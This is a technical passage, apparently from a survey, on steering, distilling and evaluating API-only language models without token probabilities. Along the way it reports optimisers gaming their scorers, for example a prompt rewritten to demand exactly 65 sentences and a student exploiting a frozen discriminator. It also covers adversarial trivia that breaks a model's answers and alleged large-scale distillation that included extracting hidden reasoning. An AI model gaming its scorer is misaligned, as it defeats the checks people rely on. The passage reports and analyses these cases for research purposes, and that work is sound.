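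| Set-up | Answers recommending a factory reset | KL from the set-up with the untrained adviser | KL from the API model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| API model alone | 1% | 0.64 | 0 |
| With the untrained adviser | 50% | 0 | 1.61 |
| With the trained adviser | 60% | 0.02 | 2.09 |

The penalty is only 0.02 nats, while the answers are 2.09 nats from those the model gives without advice. If the model without advice recommended a factory reset only once in a million answers, the distance would be 7.6 nats and the penalty would still be 0.02. Testing the safety of the API model alone would therefore reveal little about the answers users receive.

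A rewriter could do better if its reference is a model that copies every answer. The API model followed by this reference has the API model's own distribution, so the same argument limits the drift from that distribution. Ji and colleagues' rewriter is close to such a copier after its first stage of training, though they don't use a KL penalty. The limit would be loose, because a good copier gives any real correction a tiny probability, but it could be computed without logprobs from the API model.

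A single fixed prompt has no distribution to which a KL penalty could apply. Singhal and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero when they trained their prompt writer. Cai and colleagues argue that leaving the model's weights frozen provides stability similar to a KL constraint. An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows that this protection is weak. They ran GEPA in reverse to find prompt additions that hurt performance without contradicting the task. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The number of words changed in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much the answers will change.

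### Prompts that game the scorer or stop working

Optimising a prompt against a flawed scorer causes the same over-optimisation as best-of-N sampling with a large N, but the results are easier to inspect because the exploit is often written in the prompt. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised 148 prompts that automatic checks could score. TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using written criticism, changed a request for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65, and banned words that the original prompt allowed. Such changes make the answer more likely to pass the check, but also make it worse. An AI judge flagged such tricks in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from PrefPO, which compares two outputs and revises the prompt behind the worse one. The judge also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable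 than either figure.

TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length on average. Telling PrefPO's optimiser to make minimal changes kept its prompts to 2.2 times their original length and lowered the flagged share to 31%. The share of prompts that passed every check in 20 runs also fell, from 82% to 76%.

A provider's update can undo the gains from a trained prompt or adviser, because it was fitted to the old model. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from moving prompts between models. GEPA prompts fitted to Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts fitted to GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompt writer from *RLPE* read unfamiliar models' attempts before writing for them, but its prompts still lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points on GPT-5.4 nano and 1.7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt fitted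 to DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a hand-written one on both benchmarks when used with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Successive versions of one provider's model may resemble each other more than these pairs do, so the losses may be smaller. A user can check by rerunning the scored test questions on the new version, with and without the optimised prompt. For 200 questions and 1,000-token answers, this costs $16, far less than a new search.

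## Training a second model on an API model's text

An adviser or a rewriter leaves the API model unchanged. A user who wants to change the model itself can copy its behaviour into an open-weight model. In this process, called distillation, the API model is the teacher and the open-weight model is the student. Once the student behaves enough like the teacher, the user can train it with PPO, DPO or any other method that needs weights. The student also stays the same when the provider updates or retires the teacher.

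### Three forms of distillation

Sequence-level distillation is ordinary fine-tuning of a student model on a teacher model's responses. The loss is the student's negative log probability of each response, so the teacher needs to supply only text.

Token-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution. With t(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and s(v) for the student's, the loss at each position is

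−Σ t(v) ln s(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain, this equals KL(t‖s) plus a term that does not depend on the student. The method needs the teacher's logits. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), it also needs a tokeniser that both models share, and the strongest teachers usually provide neither.

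In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token. The teacher has to return logprobs for text it did not write, which chat interfaces generally do not do.

| Form | Author of the training text | Needed from the teacher | Works with text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | Teacher | Sampled responses | Yes |
| Token-level | Usually the teacher | Full next-token distributions | No |
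| On-policy | Student | Logprobs of the student's tokens | No |

### What one token tells the student

Suppose the teacher has the four-word distribution from the first section, and the student gives each word a probability of 0.25. The table shows how each kind of training signal changes the student's logits.

| | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
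| Push from the full distribution | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Push from the sample "all" | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Push from the sample "that" | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Training on the full distribution moves all four logits in the right direction at once. Training on a single sample raises the logit of one word and lowers the other three, and 8% of the time the raised word is the teacher's least likely one. Averaged over many samples, these updates equal those from the full distribution. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

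Text-only training therefore has the same target as token-level distillation but needs more data to reach it. Estimating the 0.08 probability of "that" to within 10% would take about 1,150 samples after the same opening words. Real training data rarely repeats a long context, so the student has to average over similar ones.

On-policy distillation gives one number per token. If the student writes "that", the teacher's logprob is −2.53 and the student's is −1.39. The difference, −1.14, is the token's advantage, so training makes "that" less likely. If the student had written "all", the advantage would have been +0.57. A negative advantage does not show which word would have been better. Song and Zheng point out that the other logits then rise in proportion to the student's own probabilities, so the logit of a good word that the student almost never uses rises only slightly.

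### Learning from the student's own mistakes

A student trained only on the teacher's text is not trained to recover from its own errors. After one wrong step in a proof, it has to continue from a context unlike anything in its training data, which makes another error more likely. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which the total error grows with the square of the response's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score the contexts that the student reaches.

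Thinking Machines Lab compared fine-tuning on a teacher's responses with on-policy distillation, using the 2024 AIME as the test. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 60% after fine-tuning on responses to 400,000 prompts. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts. Starting from the model that scored 60%, on-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimates that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the computation used to generate the teacher's responses is counted.

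The teacher in that experiment was an open-weight model. LMSYS (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the Miles training software, where the user hosts the teacher so that it can score the student's tokens. If the teacher is an API model that returns only text, the user needs a substitute for those scores.

### A discriminator in place of logprobs

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each response a score. A training step works as follows:

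1. The student writes eight responses to a prompt for which the user already has a response from the teacher.
2. The discriminator scores the student's responses.
3. GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on the same responses, with the loss −ln σ(teacher's score − student's score).

All the logprobs in this procedure come from models the user runs. The discriminator also estimates the information that the API withholds. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score for a response y is

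ln[teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y] + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal scores for A and B then differ by ln 16, or about 2.77. On-policy distillation computes the same log-ratio token by token, whereas the discriminator gives only one number for the whole response. A real discriminator also only approximates the ideal score.

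Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its responses to 200,000 prompts from public chatbot conversations. The responses, at about 330 tokens each, would cost about $2,600 at the output price used in earlier sections. They trained the students with one pass of sequence-level distillation, then two passes with the discriminator. For the largest student, this took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

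GPT-4o answered each test prompt itself, then rated its own answer and the student's out of ten. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two, so 50 means the answers were rated equally. In each cell below, the first number is for prompts like those in training, and the second is the average over three other test sets.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence-level | With discriminator |
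|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 and 49.8. The scale makes differences look small. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8 out of ten, the 7-billion-parameter student's rise from 49.2 to 50.8 equals about half a point. The discriminator helped most on the unfamiliar test sets, where sequence-level distillation did little for the Qwen students. Students trained with sequence-level distillation also shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that they copied its wording more than its quality.

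The 14-billion-parameter student's lead over its teacher is less convincing because its answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, against the teacher's 329, and AI judges often favour longer answers. However, human annotators preferred the discriminator-trained students to the alternatives more than half the time in nearly every comparison. The choice of judge also affects how close the students come to parity with the teacher. When Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with GAD, three other judges gave it average scores of 48.7, 45.1 and 42.6.

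### More stable and cheaper versions

The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it after its initial training, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. This kind of over-optimisation also affects best-of-N sampling.

Constant retraining can also make the discriminator worse at detecting mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each training batch from it. With the same amount of discriminator training, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD across two students and three judges. In one run, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one.

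*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the discriminator and uses DPO, which needs no logprobs from the teacher. After briefly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses, it treats each teacher response as preferred and the original student's response to the same prompt as rejected. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak GPU memory.

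This version is therefore the one to try first for general chat. It assumes the teacher's response is always better than the student's, which is reasonable when the student has 3 billion parameters and the teacher is GPT-5-Chat, but less so when the student is strong or the prompt is easy. The rejected responses also become less informative as the student moves away from its starting point.

### Scores, rubrics and critiques from the teacher

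The teacher can also judge the student's responses directly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. In the paper's own method, the teacher answers each problem four times, reads eight attempts by the student, and writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. It then checks each attempt against the criteria without seeing which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets.

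One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. One attempt had a correct factorisation but lacked the general argument, and another had a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. Scoring by the criteria gave the first attempt 0.77 and the second 0.23, while a single overall score gave them 0.70 and 0.55.

The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME with the student's reasoning mode off and on.

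| Training signal | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| Discriminator | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Teacher's overall score | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Teacher's criteria | 65.0% | 75.4% |

With reasoning off, training on the teacher's feedback raised the student's accuracy by about 40 points, but the untrained student scored even higher with reasoning on. Much of the gain probably came from the student working through problems at greater length in its answers. The teacher's overall score produced most of the improvement that the criteria did and is simpler to collect. The discriminator barely helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that it could separate this student's text from the teacher's so easily that its scores differed little between the student's better and worse attempts.

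They also ran a test with an open-weight teacher, whose logprobs they could read. The student's average score across four maths competitions was 15.6% before training, 32.8% after on-policy distillation with logprobs and 45.9% after training on the criteria. On a fixed set of attempts, the criteria gave a correct attempt a higher score than a wrong one about 90% of the time. The teacher's logprobs did so 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

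Logprobs measure how closely a response resembles the teacher's writing, so a correct solution in an unusual style can receive a low probability. The result therefore favours written criteria when the aim is correct answers. If the aim is to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including its tone and refusals, the user wants that resemblance. In these runs, the student's word choices became less like the teacher's as its accuracy rose.

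The criteria cost about $1,500 in API charges for a full run. Each prompt takes 13 calls: four for teacher answers, one for a set of criteria and eight for checks. Using fewer teacher answers is a poor way to save money, because using one instead of four cut the reasoning-off score from 65.0% to 47.1%.

A written critique can provide training targets for every token. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge comments on the student's response, and a teacher that is given the comments predicts each next token. The student learns to match these predictions without being given the comments. The judge returns only text, so it could be an API model. The teacher must supply probabilities, but Song and Zheng describe methods that use a copy of the student with extra information as the teacher.

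In the bleach example from the section on token-level steering, the student might give "No" a probability of 0.24, while its copy gives 0.90 with the API model's criticism in its prompt. Training moves the student's probability towards 0.90. This works only if the copy can interpret and apply the criticism. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the student uses a critique to rewrite its response from the last error onwards. The teacher then scores the rewrite with logprobs, so this version suits open-weight teachers.

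### Copying and aligning in one step

The user can align the student while training it to imitate the API model. If the user weights each API response by exp(reward / beta) in the fine-tuning loss, the student learns the API model's distribution reweighted by that factor. As in importance weighting, the API model's probabilities cancel, and the number of samples limits how far the target distribution can be from the API model's.

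Copying the API model first and aligning the copy afterwards allows much larger changes, but the KL penalty then measures distance from the copy, not from the API model. If the copy gives dangerous advice that the API model would not, the penalty makes that advice harder to train away.

### Errors, style and missing reasoning

Sequence-level distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. A program that checks answers can remove some of them before training, but a judge model from the teacher's family may make the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn that biased criteria would pass the teacher's biases on to the student as rules. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

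The teacher's writing style also makes training less efficient. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* argues that a teacher's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click on a web page, with its way of writing. A small student has to learn both, so it spends part of its training on phrasing that is unlikely under its own distribution.

More is lost when the API hides the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher reasons for 4,000 tokens before a 300-token answer, the user can train the student only on the answer. This matters little for a simple factual question, but with a hard proof the student learns to state conclusions without the work that led to them. The 400,000 training examples in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment included full reasoning because they came from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that shows it. Methods that reward the student's own responses avoid part of the problem,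 because the student does its own reasoning and the teacher judges only the result.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments on token-level distillation in pretraining, where stronger teachers at first improved a student of fixed size and training budget but eventually made it worse. It is uncertain whether this also applies to fine-tuning on text, so a user who can afford it should test a cheaper teacher as well.

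### Terms of use and the distillation dispute

Distillation is legal and common, but providers' terms limit it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. A small copy made for alignment research may not compete with the provider's models, but releasing its weights could change that, so the terms are worth checking before collecting data.

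In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking such terms on a large scale. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. For comparison, Ye and colleagues' 200,000 responses come to about 66 million tokens. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and to their methods, which they say include proxy services that bypass regional restrictions, shared subscriptions and attempts to extract hidden reasoning.

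The US Commerce Department had already made similar complaints to Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models.

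The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and the US official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Published examples show that distillation happens, but not how important it is. In a 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

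The agencies' advice could affect users who have nothing to do with the dispute. The agencies recommend that providers look for unusual usage patterns and "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Providers could also flag a researcher who draws a thousand responses to one prompt, or collects 200,000 to train a student model. If a provider followed this advice and misidentified the researcher, the researcher would receive altered responses with no error message, and would no longer be studying the intended model.

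## Preference labels, judge scores and confidence

A judge model's verdict is much shorter than the responses a student model learns from. It may be "A" or "B", a rating from 1 to 5, or "yes" or "no". Several alignment methods use the judge's probabilities for these answers. A user who receives only text can often estimate them by asking the judge the same question repeatedly.

### Soft preference labels

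In training from AI feedback, a judge model replaces the people who compare pairs of responses. It reads a prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and outputs the label of the better one. Suppose its logprobs are −0.51 for "A" and −1.35 for "B". These correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.26, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two probabilities gives a soft preference label of 0.70 for A, where a hard label would be 1.

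The label then trains a reward model. With s for the label and d for the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

−s ln σ(d) − (1 − s) ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d), the sigmoid of the score difference d, equals the label s. For a label of 0.70, that happens at a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while for a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected that the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the judgements with a probability of 0.7 are right.

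A text-only user can train towards the same target by sampling verdicts at temperature 1 and recording each as 1 or 0. The loss is linear in the label s, so these verdicts give the soft label's gradient on average. Over 100 similar pairs, about 70 verdicts would favour A, and the reward model would learn a score difference near 0.85. At temperature 0, all 100 verdicts would favour A and push the difference up without limit. If new pairs are cheap, one verdict on each of 20 pairs is better than 20 verdicts on one pair, because the noise averages out across the training set and the extra pairs add information.

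The order of the two responses affects the verdict. According to *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), the wording of the labels and the order of the options bias probabilities read from answer labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a response gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7. With sampled verdicts, the user can choose the order at random for each request, which requires no extra requests.

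### Averaging over the ratings

Judges that rate one response at a time give many responses the same rating. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by replacing the single rating with an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

| | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Most likely rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
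| Response Y | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

*G-Eval* averaged 20 sampled ratings per item because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time. In the example, 20 ratings of each response would give a difference of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.18, which is enough to rank X above Y with some confidence. A difference of 0.1 would need about 500 ratings of each response for the same confidence.

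In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that taking the mean of the judge's distribution worked better than taking its most likely verdict, whether the judge scored single responses, compared pairs or ranked lists. Risk-averse versions, which give more weight to the chance of a low rating, often improved the results further.

Some of the benefit of using label probabilities comes from breaking ties. In an earlier study of search ranking, a model labelled documents on a three-level relevance scale. Scores based on label probabilities reached 0.499 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.399 for the labels the model wrote. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with an open-weight model. On one collection, the model wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document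 pairs, so the written labels left most documents tied. The probabilities led by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the textual scales when tied documents kept the original search engine's order, but by much more when ties were ordered randomly.

Repeated sampling is least useful for a judge that nearly always gives the same label. If the judge gives its usual label a probability of 0.99, all 20 samples will be identical 82% of the time, and the tie remains. A user who gets only text can instead ask the judge to compare two documents directly or to use a more detailed rating scale. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, an integer scale from 0 to 4 spread out the written ratings. With ties left in their original order, these ratings did almost as well as the probabilities, scoring 0.481 compared with 0.485.

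### Reasoning before the verdict

All of this assumes that the judge answers without reasoning first. As the section on commercial interfaces showed, reasoning before the verdict pushes the final token's probability close to 0 or 1. When Bai and colleagues had their judge reason step by step, its labels were overconfident, and training went better when they clamped the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This limits the target score difference to at most 0.41, however certain the judge seemed.

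Wang and colleagues found the same effect on ratings. Reasoning narrowed the distribution, which often made the judge less accurate when they used the mean.

Instead of sampling several verdicts from a reasoning judge, a developer can read the logprobs of a judge that answers without reasoning first. This gives a graded score in one request but may be less accurate on difficult questions.

### The arithmetic of counting

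If an answer has probability p, its share of n independent samples has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.7 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.10. It is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so cutting it to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples. A rare event may not appear in the samples at all. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p.

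| Probability | Aim | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Standard error of 0.10 | about 20 |
| 0.7 | Standard error of 0.01 | 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | 95% chance of one sighting | about 30,000 |
| 4 × 10^-44 | 95% chance of one sighting | about 8 × 10^43 |

The last row is an ordinary response of 200 tokens with an average logprob of −0.5 per token, which gives a sequence logprob of −100.

The samples must be independent, which a watermark may prevent. If a judge uses 500 tokens of hidden reasoning per verdict, 20 verdicts cost $0.40 and 2,100 cost $42 at the output price used in earlier sections. Using 20 verdicts per comparison is affordable for a few hundred important comparisons. Using 2,100 makes sense only for a single quantity that matters a great deal, such as how often a model agrees to one particular dangerous request. The 30,000 samples would cost $600, and if none showed the behaviour,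 the user could conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.0001.

### Threshold queries

A user who can set a logit bias and a temperature of 0 can do far better than counting. At temperature 0, a judge that may only answer "A" or "B" picks the one with the larger logit. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this to compare the hidden probability of "A" with any threshold t. The user adds

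−ln[t / (1 − t)]

to the logit of "A", and the judge then answers "A" exactly when its probability was at least t. For a threshold of 0.9, the bias is −2.20.

Each repeat of the query, with the threshold set at the middle of the remaining range, halves that range. If the hidden probability is 0.7, the judge answers "A" at a threshold of 0.5, "B" at 0.75 and "A" at 0.625. After six requests the range is 1/64 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value. Estimating the same probability by counting sampled answers takes 2,100 samples for a standard error of 0.01. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of search to recover hidden logits.

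Plaud and colleagues ask what a user can learn from only one query per question, which costs no more than an ordinary test of the judge. One such quantity is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome recorded as 1 or 0. For each question, the user draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and makes the query. The estimate is

- 2 × (1 − t) if the correct answer was "A" and the judge's probability fell below t
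- 2 × t if the correct answer was "B" and the probability was at least t
- 0 otherwise

If "A" is correct and the hidden probability is 0.7, the true squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Thresholds up to 0.7 contribute nothing, and each threshold t above 0.7 contributes 2 × (1 − t). Averaging over all thresholds gives exactly 0.09. A single estimate is very noisy, but the extra variance is at most 1/3 per question, which adds a standard error of at most about 0.018 over 1,000 questions.

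Other measures are harder to estimate. The logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so its one-query estimate is unstable. If the judge gives a correct answer a probability of 0.01, the extra variance for that question is about 78, compared with at most 1 on average for a perfectly calibrated judge. Estimates of calibration error, the average gap between probabilities and actual frequencies, also converge slowly. Under Plaud and colleagues' bounds, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many questions with full probabilities and about 316 times as many with one-bit answers. These are upper bounds, and a better estimator may exist.

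The method can also correct the judge's probabilities. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every answer by the same number, and a number below 1 makes overconfident probabilities more moderate. Plaud and colleagues show how to fit that number from one-bit answers, without access to the probabilities.

Few leading commercial models both accept these settings and answer without reasoning. Those that do may also return logprobs, which are simpler to use, so the queries are most useful on services that accept a logit bias but return only text.

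### Confidence in an answer

A user may also want to know how likely an answer is to be correct. The model's probability of writing the answer, which text-only methods try to replace, is only a proxy for this, and alignment training can make it a worse one. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's result for GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. This metric groups answers by probability and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

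The easiest substitute for token probabilities is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that confidence stated in words or numbers was usually better calibrated than token probabilities for the chat models of the time, and often halved the calibration error. Stated confidence still tends to be too high, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, but its calibration has improved in some later models. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini*, reports much lower calibration errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

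A model's stated confidence is also generated text, and training can shape it separately from the answer. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning leads a model to state poorly calibrated probabilities even when its internal estimates are better.

Agreement among repeated answers is harder to distort in this way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on short factual questions. The OpenAI models tested consistently overstated their confidence. When they answered each question 100 times, the frequency of an answer was a better guide to its accuracy, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. Ten or twenty requests would give a coarser estimate of that frequency.

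Counting works only if the user can tell which answers agree. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about when a bridge opened. Seven mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1930. If the user counts exact wordings, the answers look completely inconsistent, with an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first, which gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80 nats.

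*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to group answers that imply each other, then calculates entropy over the groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, this semantic entropy scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard version weights each answer by its sequence probability, but a version that only counts the answers in each group performed similarly, so the method also works for users who get only text.

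Semantic entropy is not a probability, and a value of 0.80 nats could correspond to many different error rates. Like any method based on agreement, it also fails if the model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

A user can also estimate confidence with a surrogate model, by giving the same question to an open-weight model and reading its probability for the answer. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) scored each method by GPT-4's accuracy on the answers that the method rated most confident, averaged over different cut-offs. A surrogate's probabilities did better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 question sets. Combining the two raised the average score from 80.5% for stated confidence alone to 84.6%.

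This is surprising, since the surrogate was often the weaker model. It probably works because the same questions are difficult for both models. So a surrogate can help decide which answers to check, but its probabilities don't show how likely the API model is to give a particular answer, and they are a poor basis for estimating that model's safety.

| Substitute | Requests to the API model | Reported performance | Main weakness |
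|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One | Often half the calibration error of token probabilities | Usually too high |
| Agreement among samples | 10 to 100 | Close to actual accuracy for o1-preview | Needs answers that match |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 | 0.790 at separating wrong from right answers | Not a probability |
| Surrogate's probabilities | None beyond the answer | Better than stated confidence on 9 of 12 question sets | Describes another model |

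The results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. The first two rows concern calibration, and the other two concern how well a method orders answers. A method can order answers well even when its numbers are far too high. A user with some labelled answers can correct the numbers afterwards, so good ordering is usually more valuable than good calibration.

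### Decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, the first of what it calls decision models. The user supplies a text, a question and a set of permitted short answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Perplexity and Cloudflare soon released open-weight versions.

OpenAI released its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, as a beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, with up to 400 questions per request. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three kinds of answer. A predicate estimates the probability that a condition is true, a choice picks one of the user's options, and a score rates the input against ordered levels in a rubric. In *Release*, Willison (2026) gives an example in which a predicate tests whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals and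 returns a probability of 0.0.

The service returns a probability for each option in a choice question, so a user could offer the options "A" and "B" and use the probabilities as a soft preference label. Willison gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders, at 1,000 tokens per request, would cost about $20.

The numbers take the form of probabilities, and OpenAI presents the predicate's output as an estimate of whether a condition holds. That estimate may not equal the rate at which GPT-6 Luna would write "yes" if asked in a normal conversation. The service also gives no information about the probabilities of GPT-6 Astra or any other model. It can replace a judge's logprobs, but not those of a policy or a reference model.

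### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Two early tests of the Decisions API, both done before general availability, had mixed results. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) tested how well it picked out relevant documents from 30 search results. With a separate yes-or-no question about each document, the Brier score was 0.026 on a set of scientific claims, which hev mind takes as a sign of good average calibration. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if one document in 30 is relevant, a model that answered 1/30 every time would score 0.032.

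The probabilities were also sharply peaked. Discarding every document with a probability below 0.1 left 5.7% of the candidates but lost 26% of the relevant ones. Asking the model to choose among all 30 documents in one question ranked them better than asking separate questions did, so it is probably better to ask for comparisons where possible.

The second test, in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), gave six decision models 100 records of conversations with an apartment-leasing agent. People had already marked the failures. OpenAI's model separated failures from successes best. Saha warns against the default threshold of 0.50, because a model that gave every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10 would separate them perfectly but flag none of the failures.

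Researchers have tested Jev's calibration more thoroughly. TypeSafe trained it to return calibrated probabilities, but when Zhuang and colleagues compared them with human judgements of relevance, only 66% of the passages it rated above 0.9 were relevant. Jev returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of 2,786 passages, and 158 of those were wrong. An exact 0 or 1 is a bad training label because no finite scores minimise the reward model's loss. Clamping the labels, as Bai and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

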